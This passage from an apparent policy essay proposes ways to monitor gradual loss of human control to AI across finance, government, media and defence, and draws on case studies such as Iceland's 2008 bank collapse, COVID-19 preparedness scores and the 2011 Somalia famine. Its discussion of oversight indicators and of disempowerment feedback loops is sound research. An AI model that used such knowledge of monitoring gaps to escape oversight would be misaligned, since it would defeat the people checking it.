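All four sectors are below 1,800. Suppose the other suppliers have 40 units of spare capacity between them, which any sector could use. Each sector's regulator can correctly conclude that its sector would survive the loss of A. But if A fails in all four sectors on the same day, they need 100 units and only 40 are available.

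Merging the four markets into one makes the problem harder to see. A has 25 percent of the combined market and each of the other 25 suppliers has less than 4 percent, so the combined HHI is only about 860. A cross-sector system would do better to list the sectors where each supplier supports critical services, and to compare the total work those sectors would have to move with the spare capacity available to all of them.

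The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 76 percent of the financial firms and 48 percent of the regulators it surveyed used OpenAI's models. A flaw in one of these models could therefore mislead a bank and the officials who check it in the same way. Surveys of banks alone or regulators alone would not reveal this shared risk. The two percentages don't show how often this could happen, because they cover minor uses as well as critical ones and do not pair banks with their own regulators.

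The shares of firms using each supplier cannot be used to calculate the HHI either, because many firms use several suppliers. The shares for OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek were 76, 57, 35 and 15 percent. Their squares add up to 10,475, which exceeds the index's maximum of 10,000. Monitors would need each supplier's share of the work rather than its share of customers.

Some regulators now supervise shared suppliers directly. A cloud outage in October 2025 hit many financial firms at once, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* recounts. In November 2025, the EU named 19 technology companies as critical to its financial industry, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). Britain began with four cloud and technology companies, which regulators started to oversee in July 2026 (FCA,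 *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). It named five more that November, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). European regulators have signalled that the EU's rules could also reach specialist AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026).

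These regimes judge suppliers by their importance to finance, so they could overlook a company like A, which is important because it serves four sectors at once. The Financial Stability Board encourages financial authorities to share information with non-financial ones, and suggests that competition authorities could contribute market data. Outages also provide an easy way to compare sectors. If banks, ministries and newsrooms each recorded how much work they finished during the same outage, the comparison would reveal dependence that isn't recorded in any contract.

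### Small declines in every sector

Analysts who read several sectors together can also detect a slow decline earlier, just as a national total shows a doubling that ten regional agencies miss. Sectors count different things, so they need a common test. A good candidate is the share of deliberately planted errors that each sector catches.

Suppose each of the four sectors plants 200 errors a year, and the share that reviewers catch falls from 80 to 74 percent in all of them. In a single sector, chance alone would produce a fall this large about one year in 13, so a regulator might reasonably wait. Across all 800 errors, chance would produce it only about one year in 470.

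The combined result shows that the decline is probably real, but not that people in the four sectors have independently become careless. If all four use the same model and its latest version makes subtler mistakes, that one update could explain the whole decline. Monitors should check for shared suppliers before treating the four trends as independent evidence. *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a related European Central Bank finding that the same technology can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks.

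### When one system corrects another

Shared suppliers affect several sectors at once, while spillovers pass from one sector to the next. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these links can carry harmful influence as well as good. Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but the tobacco industry also spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes.

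That example also supports the optimist, since many governments later taxed tobacco heavily and restricted its advertising, and smoking became less acceptable. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that this correction came from doctors, voters and officials who still had influence. The tobacco case therefore shows that the links do not guarantee protection, but leaves open whether damage usually outweighs it.

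A less obvious argument is that using one system to repair another may only move the problem from one to the other. Suppose AI takes over most paid work and the government supports people by taxing AI companies. Household incomes recover, but citizens now depend on the government for their income, while it no longer depends on them for revenue. This shifts economic influence from citizens to the state.

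How much this matters depends on the design of the remedy. A monthly benefit that ministers can cancel gives them more leverage than company shares that people own outright, although a government can also tax or seize shares. The argument is a reason to pair every remedy with an indicator from the system that takes on the burden. The first three columns of the table follow Kulveit and colleagues, and the last lists what monitors could measure.

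| Remedy | What it should repair | What it may weaken | Indicator to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state redistributes income from AI | People's economic position | The state's dependence on its citizens | Share of public revenue from wages and household spending |
| The state regulates AI's influence on culture | Culture | People's ability to hold the state to account | Share of content restrictions that independent courts overturn |
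| Citizens get more direct power over the state | The state | Protection against harmful shifts in culture | Share of referendum material that comes from a few AI systems |

An economic dashboard would record the first remedy as a complete success.

Whether losses that spread back and forth between systems end in catastrophe depends on the strength of the links. Suppose each point of influence that people lose over the economy costs them a points over the state, and each point they lose over the state costs them b more points over the economy. An initial loss of one point in the economy then grows to

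total loss = 1 + ab + (ab)² + … = 1 / (1 − ab)

as long as ab is below 1. If a and b are both 0.5, the total is 1.33 points, so the feedback adds a third. If both are 0.9, the total is 5.3 points. If ab is 1 or more, the loss keeps growing until people have no influence left to lose. All three cases count as mutual reinforcement, but only the last one leads from a small loss to complete disempowerment. Nobody has measured a or b, and real links would probably change in strength over time. Earth scientists have a similar gap, since they have mapped links between planetary boundaries without yet adjusting the limits for them.

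### Testing for spillovers in rule-making

The natural place to look for spillovers is where one kind of power turns into another, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's role in lobbying and financial regulation. They offer no data, but Garvey and colleagues report that some financial regulators already use AI to analyse responses to public consultations and to draft policy. A bank could therefore use AI to write its response, and the regulator could use AI, possibly the same model, to summarise it.

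Useful records would include how much AI companies spend on lobbying, which consultation responses were written with AI help, which responses officials read in full, and whose proposals reach the final rule. Text detectors could estimate AI use in the responses, with the same errors they make on newspaper articles. Regulators would have to disclose which responses officials read in full.

These series would almost certainly correlate, because AI use is growing nearly everywhere. If AI's share of lobbying letters rose from 10 to 20, 30 and 40 percent over four years, and its share of regulators' summaries rose from 5 to 10, 15 and 20 percent, the correlation would be 1. Cheaper models could explain both increases. The OECD handbook makes the same point about its technology index, which correlates with GDP per head. Technology may make countries rich, or wealth may let them buy more of it.

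The handbook mentions the Granger test of whether earlier values of one series help predict another. The test needs a long run of data for every series, which AI monitoring lacks. The test can also mislead. For example, if cheaper models reach lobbyists a year before they reach ministries, AI lobbying will seem to cause AI rule-making even if neither affects the other.

An experiment would give stronger evidence. A regulator with 400 consultation responses could give staff a random half in full and the other half as AI summaries, then compare which proposals reached the draft rule. If proposals from large companies did better in the summarised half, the summaries would be the likely cause. This would measure only one link in one agency, and a claim about the whole loop would require similar evidence for the other links, including whether the resulting rules made those companies richer.

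### Average, geometric mean or minimum

Once several sectors have scores, somebody will want to combine them. Suppose a score for "human control retained" gives the share of decisions in a sector that people could take back in practice, and that finance, administration and media score 0.9 while defence scores 0.1. Three common methods give very different results:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
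|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/4) | 0.52 |
| Minimum | the lowest score | 0.10 |

With an arithmetic mean, a gain in one sector fully makes up for an equal loss in another. The handbook calls this compensability and illustrates it with two countries, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 and the other 6, 6, 6 and 6. Both average 6, although life in the two countries would be very different. Each score also adds to the mean independently of the others. The handbook considers such independence unrealistic for ecosystems, because several acidifying pollutants together harm plants more than the sum of their separate effects. If Kulveit and colleagues are even partly right about spillovers, independence is unrealistic for human control too.

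The geometric mean allows only partial compensation. In the handbook's example, it gives the uneven country 2.14 and the even one 6. With defence at 0.1, perfect scores everywhere else would raise the four-sector result only to 0.56. Governments also have more incentive to work on the weakest sector, because improving it raises the result most. Raising defence from 0.1 to 0.2 lifts the result from 0.52 to 0.62, while raising finance from 0.9 to 1 lifts it only to 0.53. The arithmetic mean would rise by 0.025 in both cases. But a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so the method needs a scale on which zero means no control.

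Choosing the minimum assumes that the weakest sector determines the whole result. This may be right if losing control of the armed forces would make control of newspapers irrelevant. But if one sector scored 0.1 and the other three then fell to 0.1 as well, the minimum would not change, even though the decline would be a disaster. Measurement error also tends to make the minimum too low. If all four true scores were 0.5 and each estimate had a typical error of 0.1, the lowest estimate would average about 0.4.

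Another way to rule out compensation, according to the handbook, is to compare cases in pairs and count how many indicators favour each. The resulting rankings can be circular. In an example that dates back to the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785, 33 of 60 indicators rank a above b, 42 rank b above c, and 35 rank c above a. A monitoring office that compared three years this way might be unable to say which was worst.

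Statisticians sometimes give less weight to indicators that move together, to avoid counting the same thing twice. The handbook warns against doing this automatically, since two correlated indicators may measure different things. Here it would also hide part of what the system was built to find, because scores that move together may be the main evidence of a common supplier. The CISS, by contrast, rises when markets come under stress together.

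### Publishing a profile with coverage scores

A profile is a dashboard of the sector scores, and it preserves differences that are lost in a total. In the handbook's technology index, Finland scores 74 overall and Japan 70. But Finland scores 19 for patents and 86 for internet use, while Japan scores 100 for patents and 21 for internet use. A government that saw only the totals would not know what to improve.

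Each score should appear beside its surveillance coverage, here the share of decisions that monitors could observe. If nothing is known about the rest, the true score lies between

lowest = coverage × score and highest = coverage × score + (1 − coverage).

With invented coverage figures for the four sectors, the profile would look like this:

| Sector | Score | Coverage | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
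| Finance | 0.9 | 80% | 0.72–0.92 |
| Public administration | 0.9 | 60% | 0.54–0.94 |
| Media | 0.9 | 30% | 0.27–0.97 |
| Defence | 0.1 | 5% | 0.01–0.96 |

The three scores of 0.9 no longer look alike, and the true value behind the alarmingly low score for defence could be almost anything. Yet that score pulled the geometric mean down to 0.52 and is also the minimum. Even the arithmetic mean, reported as 0.70, could be between 0.38 and 0.95.

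These are worst-case ranges, and a random sample of decisions would make them much narrower. Such a sample may be possible in finance, where supervisors can demand any file. Armed forces would probably choose which decisions to show, so the range for defence should stay wide.

A single number would still make a better headline. One solution is to set a floor for every sector and report each sector that falls below it, along with its coverage. With a floor of 0.5, the headline would be that defence scored 0.1 and that monitors saw 5 percent of its decisions. Readers could then see that the next step is to inspect more defence decisions, which they could not learn from a combined score of 0.52.

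## What monitoring systems miss and why warnings go unanswered

Inspecting more cases helps only if the inspectors measure the right thing. By August 2008, Iceland's financial regulator had tested how the country's large banks would cope with heavy losses. That month, economists from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which reviews its members' economies, concluded that the banking system looked resilient. Nearly nine-tenths of it collapsed in early October, according to the Central Bank of Iceland's *Financial Stability*.

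### Iceland's banks in 2008

The most reassuring indicator was the capital ratio, a bank's capital as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. The legal minimum was 8 percent. IPE, an investment news service, reported that in the regulator's mid-2008 stress test, Glitnir's ratio fell only from 11.2 to 10.8 percent and Landsbanki's from 10.3 to 9.4. Earlier that year the Central Bank of Iceland (2008) had called the banks robust, partly because of tests like these.

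Such a test shows whether a bank could absorb losses on its loans and shares, but not whether it could repay its own lenders if they all refused to renew their loans. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Wagner, 2010), a study for the IMF's evaluation office, recounts that analysts outside the IMF had already warned of this danger. They pointed out that the three largest banks raised almost all their money from financial markets and lent to companies they were connected with.

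Two other indicators were alarming. Bank assets had grown from about 100 percent of GDP in 2003 to almost 1,000 percent. At that size, a loss of 5 percent equals half a year's national output, which is more than a government can easily cover. The other was the price of insurance against the three banks' failure, which the IMF (2008) put at nearly 1,000 basis points in September, or 10 percent of the insured debt per year. If investors expected to lose 60 percent of their money in a failure, that price implied

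chance of failure = 10 / 60 = 17 percent a year,

or about one in six for each bank. Investors also charge extra for bearing risk, so their real estimate was probably somewhat lower.

IMF staff had noticed many of the dangers. The IMF's *Iceland* (2008), their August review of the banks, said that capital might not provide an adequate buffer. Wagner found that the review nevertheless ended on a reassuring note, while a separate IMF report on the Icelandic economy that month was close to alarming. Across all the countries she studied, a lack of critical data did not seem to matter much. She puts more weight on group-think, poor analysis of how trouble spreads between countries, and incentives that discouraged staff from disagreeing.

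Good readings had also led to less frequent monitoring. The IMF (2018) acknowledged that for a while it had reviewed Iceland every 24 months instead of every 12 because it saw little vulnerability. It did the same with Cyprus, which also went on to have a deep crisis.

### Preparedness scores and COVID-19 deaths

Iceland is a single case, but COVID-19 tested the Global Health Security Index in almost every country at once. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US security organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the index in October 2019, weeks before the pandemic. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, and the United States came first with 83.5.

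Early studies found that the Global Health Security Index was a poor guide to how countries fared in the COVID-19 pandemic. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, found that countries with higher scores tended to have more reported deaths per head by July 2020, although the correlation was weak (r = 0.31). Once they allowed for other factors, the score no longer predicted the death rate, while each extra percentage point of people aged 65 or over was associated with a death rate about 10 percent higher. The index also did little to predict how quickly a country found its first case, most of which was explained by the number of infected travellers likely to arrive from China. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*,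 reached a similar conclusion for the members of the OECD.

These studies used reported deaths, which depend on a country's ability to count them. A country with a score of 80 that has 200 deaths per 100,000 people and records 95 percent of them would report 190. A country with a score of 40 that has 300 and records 30 percent would report 90, so the better-prepared country would seem to have done twice as badly. Too little testing tends to make a country's antibiotic resistance look worse, but here undercounting deaths makes a country look better. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) supports this explanation. In that study, higher scores had no clear link with reported death rates, but they were associated with somewhat lower rates after adjustment for missing records and age.

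Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, made the best-known correction, for 183 countries. They replaced reported deaths with excess deaths, the number above what would have been normal without the pandemic, and then allowed for age by calculating

mortality ratio = excess deaths / Σ uᵢpᵢ,

where uᵢ is the American COVID-19 death rate in age group i and pᵢ is the number of people of that age in the country. A ratio of 2 means twice as many deaths as the country would have had at American rates. Without the age adjustment, the correlation between score and excess deaths was 0.11. With it, the correlation was –0.39, so better-prepared countries did do better. The link held after Ledesma and colleagues allowed for income.

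This result is weaker than it appears. A correlation of –0.39 accounts for about 15 percent of the variation between countries. The link also disappeared when the researchers used estimates of excess deaths from WHO or *The Economist* instead of those from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. According to the GHS Index website, some of the researchers work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The best predictors had little to do with epidemics. Government effectiveness had a correlation of –0.60 with the mortality ratio, compared with –0.12 for real-time disease surveillance and –0.03 for emergency response operations.

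How well an index appears to predict outcomes also depends on when it is evaluated. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that across major EU countries and Britain the correlation between score and death rate was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was –0.55 by July 2021. An evaluation done only in the first summer would have linked higher scores to higher death rates, the opposite of the later result.

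Later work has narrowed the claim further. *The Global Health Security Index*, by Boyd, Baker and Wilson, summarises their December 2025 study, which separated islands from other places. A non-island country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 could expect about 27 fewer if its score were 10 points higher. Among islands, the score made no difference, and excess deaths averaged 59 per 100,000, against 193 elsewhere. Many islands had closed their borders, which adds little to a country's score.

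*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared 59 countries and found that those with higher preparedness scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The link mostly faded when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately. Advanced economies scored about 10 points higher on average and had fewer excess deaths, which is enough to produce an overall link even if the score makes no difference within either group. But both groups are small, so the analysis could have missed a modest real effect. If wealth saves lives partly by paying for laboratories, comparing equally rich countries also removes some of the benefit of preparedness. The index seems to be a fair guide to a country's general capacity, but it poorly predicts whether that country will do better than others that are equally rich.

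### Measuring what is easy to count

The Global Health Security Index relies on publicly available information, so it is easy to check. But a published emergency plan is much easier to find than evidence that officials would follow it.

Iceland's foreign-currency reserves show the same problem. The IMF's table for September 2008 listed them as enough to cover a little over three months of imports. This measure is standard, and the data for it are always available. But it did not include Iceland's foreign debts, which were largely those of its banks and came to about 550 percent of GDP.

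Monitors can find such gaps by listing the steps that would lead to the harm and marking those that no indicator covers. For Iceland, the list might have had three steps: foreign lenders refuse to renew their loans, the banks run out of foreign currency, and the central bank cannot lend them enough. The ratio of the central bank's reserves to the banks' foreign debts due within a year would have covered the last step. When the missing quantity is expensive to measure, a small sample is often enough, as in the Indonesian survey of resistant infections.

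### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once authorities use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but the idea, now called Goodhart's law, applies wherever people benefit when an indicator looks good.

For example, laboratory tests overstated how much the CO₂ emissions of new cars fell in the EU, which in 2009 set binding limits on average emissions as measured in those tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that cars emitted about 9 percent more on the road than in the test in 2001, and about 42 percent more in 2015. Official emissions fell over that period from roughly 170 to 120 grams per kilometre, or 29 percent. By these estimates, emissions on the road fell only 8 percent, from about 185 to 170 grams. Some of the gap came from legal ways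 of preparing a car for the test, which inspectors looking for fraud would have missed.

The researchers found the gap because they had a second measure, drivers' own fuel records, which nobody was trying to improve. If two measures of the same thing used to move together but diverge after one becomes a target, the target is more likely to be wrong. The EU has since changed the test and required new cars to record their fuel consumption on the road. Carmakers may eventually learn to influence those readings too, so the independent check has to continue.

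### Shifting baselines

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described what he called shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses against them. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and takes those as normal.

Interviews with fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California support this. Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues reported in 2005 that old fishers named five times as many depleted species as young ones did. The young fishers named fewer because they had never seen the others in large numbers.

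Comparing each year with recent years can build the same error into a monitoring system. If a fish stock shrinks by 3 percent a year and an agency compares it with the average of the previous ten years, the stock will be about 16 percent below that average every year. An alarm set to sound at 20 percent below average will never go off, even though only 22 percent of the fish are left after 50 years.

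Comparing the latest reading with one from a fixed year would immediately reveal the decline, if records from that year exist. Where they don't, old logbooks and photographs can sometimes substitute. Publishing comparisons with both a fixed year and a recent average is better than choosing one, because the recent average still helps detect sudden changes. A fixed baseline can also be disputed, as the revised estimate of ocean acidity in 1750 showed.

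### Threats that fit no category

Wagner found that before 2008 the IMF's main crisis scenario was that investors would suddenly sell their dollar assets, making the dollar plunge and interest rates jump. IMF staff tested Swiss banks against this scenario. When the crisis came, investors instead bought dollars for safety, and interest rates fell to new lows. The IMF had largely overlooked the "shadow banking system" of American firms that lent like banks without being regulated as banks. It had also largely overlooked the chance that trouble would spread from rich countries to the rest of the world. When IMF staff considered contagion at all, they expected it to spread in the opposite direction.

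Cases that fit no existing category are a better place to look for new threats than more data in the existing categories. In 1981, American health statistics had no category for AIDS, but a technician at the Centers for Disease Control noticed repeated requests for pentamidine, a rarely used pneumonia drug, for patients with no known reason to need it. She could see the pattern because all such requests came to one office.

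A monitoring system can copy this arrangement by giving one person the job of reading everything filed under "other" and the authority to open an inquiry. Most of what that person reads will be noise, but the creeping crises that Boin and colleagues describe tend to fall between existing responsibilities, so the "other" category is a sensible place to look for them.

### The 2011 famine in Somalia

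Sometimes monitoring works but its warnings go unanswered. On 20 July 2011 the United Nations declared a famine in two regions of southern Somalia. Seal and Bailey (2013), in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, cite an estimate that the famine killed 258,000 people.

Two monitoring groups, one of them the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), had been warning of a disaster for 11 months. Bailey (2012), in *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, counted 78 bulletins and more than 50 briefings. In March 2011 the groups warned specifically of famine, according to FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012). Yet the amount aid agencies requested and the pace of donations changed little. By the day of the famine declaration, donors had given $309 million that year. They gave more in the next month than in the previous seven, bringing the total to $625 million.

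A famine declaration requires that many people are already starving or dying. By then it is usually too late for the cheapest measures, such as buying herders' animals while they still sell for a decent price.

### Why donors and agencies waited

Bailey interviewed 30 people from donor governments, aid agencies and monitoring groups. He found that many agencies had no clearly identified person responsible for deciding whether to respond. Local staff read the bulletins, but headquarters controlled the decision. Staff often forwarded a warning by email and felt they had done their part. Some agencies kept no record of who had decided what, so nobody could later be held responsible for failing to act. A duty to act or explain, like the one attached to the ESRB's recommendations, would at least have required agencies to put a refusal in writing.

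Donor officials did have a decision to make, but the incentives favoured waiting:

| | Famine comes | Famine does not come |
|---|---|---|
| Official pays early | Fewer people die, but nobody can prove it | The money looks wasted, and the decision is easy to trace |
| Official waits | Many people die, but all donors share the blame | Nobody notices |

An official who funds aid early risks personal blame if the predicted famine does not occur and gets little credit if the aid prevents it. One interviewee told Bailey that agencies were asking officials "to put their jobs on the line". Television coverage makes inaction politically damaging for ministers, but there is little to film until people are already starving.

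The content of the warnings may have made it easier for donors to wait. Forecasters wrote about rainfall and food prices, while donors wanted to know how many people would die. A donor told Bailey that a February warning about the coming rains did not help release money. Forecasts of deaths would probably have had more effect, but they are less reliable that far ahead.

Fatigue also seems to have played a part. Malnutrition in many areas of Somalia was permanently above the emergency threshold, and one aid worker said that the map was "painted red every year". An indicator that always signals an emergency can't show when conditions get worse. A map of changes since the same month of the previous year would have made 2011 look different, though it would also have hidden how bad an ordinary year was. The evidence comes mostly from interviews, so it is hard to say how much fatigue mattered.

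Politics probably mattered more than any of this. The Islamist group al Shabaab controlled the worst-affected areas and had banned the UN's World Food Programme. Under American law, aid workers faced up to 15 years in prison if supplies reached the group. Funding for the region halved between 2008 and 2011, mainly because the United States withdrew support. Seal and Bailey argue that agencies need five things to respond in time: staff in the area, access to people in need, money, the capacity to run programmes, and legal protection. All five were in doubt in Somalia, and a better forecast would not have supplied any of them.

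The same drought struck Kenya and Ethiopia, where al Shabaab did not govern, and the response there was late too, so Somalia's case may still be relevant to warnings in general. According to Oxfam (2012), the first signs appeared in August 2010, but the full response came only after the rains had failed a second time. Politics can also speed up a response. Donors reacted slowly to Ethiopia's food crisis in 2000, when they were frustrated by its war with Eritrea, and much faster in 2003, when it had become an ally against terrorism.

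Bailey's main remedy is to agree on decisions in advance. Agencies would draw up plans in phases, starting with measures that are useful even if no famine follows, and donors would release money for each phase when an agreed indicator reached a set level. Acting on a warning would no longer depend on a brave official, but governments would lose power, and Bailey expects them to resist.

### When monitors lose money or independence

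FEWS NET shut down in 2025 when the Trump administration halted most American foreign aid. It returned in June after several months offline, and its management was to move to the State Department, according to Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID’s flagship famine warning system, is back online*. Britain's Fleming Fund for antibiotic-resistance laboratories also closed because of a general cut in aid.

FEWS NET's coverage was still incomplete after it returned. WNYC's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* reports that in August 2026 its map showed only a grey outline for Somalia, where a food crisis was affecting about 6.5 million people. A regular outlook published that month also left out Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen, all countries where the administration had cut aid. The aid cuts do not prove that anyone removed these countries for political reasons, but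 readers can no longer assume that a country missing from the outlook is safe.

Having two famine-warning systems offers some protection. The UN-led system depends more on governments, and Sudan's government stopped cooperating with it in 2024. FEWS NET could still report on Sudan because it did not need that government's approval (WYSU, 2025). The protection is weaker if both systems use the same surveys. The Center for Global Development, a US think tank, reports that fewer than half of the child-malnutrition surveys planned for Sudan in 2025 took place, despite the famine there, and that nobody now monitors some places thought to be less vulnerable.

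A monitor can also lose its independence while keeping its budget. Wagner found that the IMF clearly warned emerging economies about credit booms and risky lending, but seldom warned rich countries with the same problems. She lists self-censorship among the causes. IMF staff also tended to trust American and British supervisors because they considered them sophisticated, so it is hard to separate timidity from misplaced respect. A simple test for either problem is to compare what a monitor tells powerful and weak members whose indicators are similar.

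### The same problems in monitoring AI

Several of these weaknesses already affect the monitoring of AI. The Financial Stability Board found that authorities have a harder time monitoring the vulnerabilities AI creates than counting who uses it, partly because data are scarce and AI systems are not transparent. Firms hold most of the data, and they have a reason to disclose little if they expect unfavorable findings to bring new rules. Public incident counts cannot fill the gap because users never notice or report many incidents.

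The Board also encourages authorities to try AI tools in their own monitoring. They may need these tools because there are so many records to read. But if a bank and its supervisor rely on the same model, they may both miss the same errors. People could estimate how often this happens by reading a random sample of the records without AI.

Testing human oversight with planted errors shows whether a reviewer notices a fault, but not whether the organisation then acts on it. Managers may delay because fixing the fault would mean admitting legal liability, or because nobody has the authority to switch the system off. A fuller test would follow a planted warning through the organisation and record who received it, who decided what to do, and how long they took. Such a test would have exposed the problem in Somalia, where 78 bulletins warned of the danger but did not lead to timely action.

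### The case for acting on imperfect indicators

An imperfect indicator still helps decision-makers if it improves on the alternative, which is often guesswork or waiting for the disaster.

Famine costs show how low the bar can be. Bailey cites a study for Britain's aid ministry that compared early action with an emergency response to drought. If early action makes the emergency response unnecessary, it saves money whenever

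chance of a crisis > cost of early action / cost of emergency response.

In Wajir, a district of Kenya, the cost was $85 million for early action and $257 million for an emergency response, so acting early saves money on average if the chance of a crisis is above 33 percent. In southern Ethiopia the costs were $209 million and $1,614 million, and the threshold is 13 percent. Donors there could respond to seven warnings, six of them false, and still spend less than on one emergency. The calculation leaves out the lives saved, and counting them would strengthen the case for early action. But it also assumes that early action prevents the entire emergency cost. If it prevented only half, the thresholds would double to 66 and 26 percent.

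Indicators that fail as forecasts can still improve general precautions. Wagner judged the IMF much better at advising countries to prepare for shocks than at predicting the one that came. In good years it urged many of them to reduce public deficits and strengthen bank supervision, which helps in most crises. The studies of COVID-19 deaths suggest the same. Even if a preparedness score cannot rank two rich neighbours, its parts can show a health ministry which laboratories or plans it lacks.

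Somalia also provides some direct evidence. In early 2017 FEWS NET and its partner again warned of famine there. Donors paid much sooner than in 2011, and the UN did not declare a famine. Aid agencies had better access by then and people remembered the 2011 famine, so the warnings don't fully explain the better outcome.
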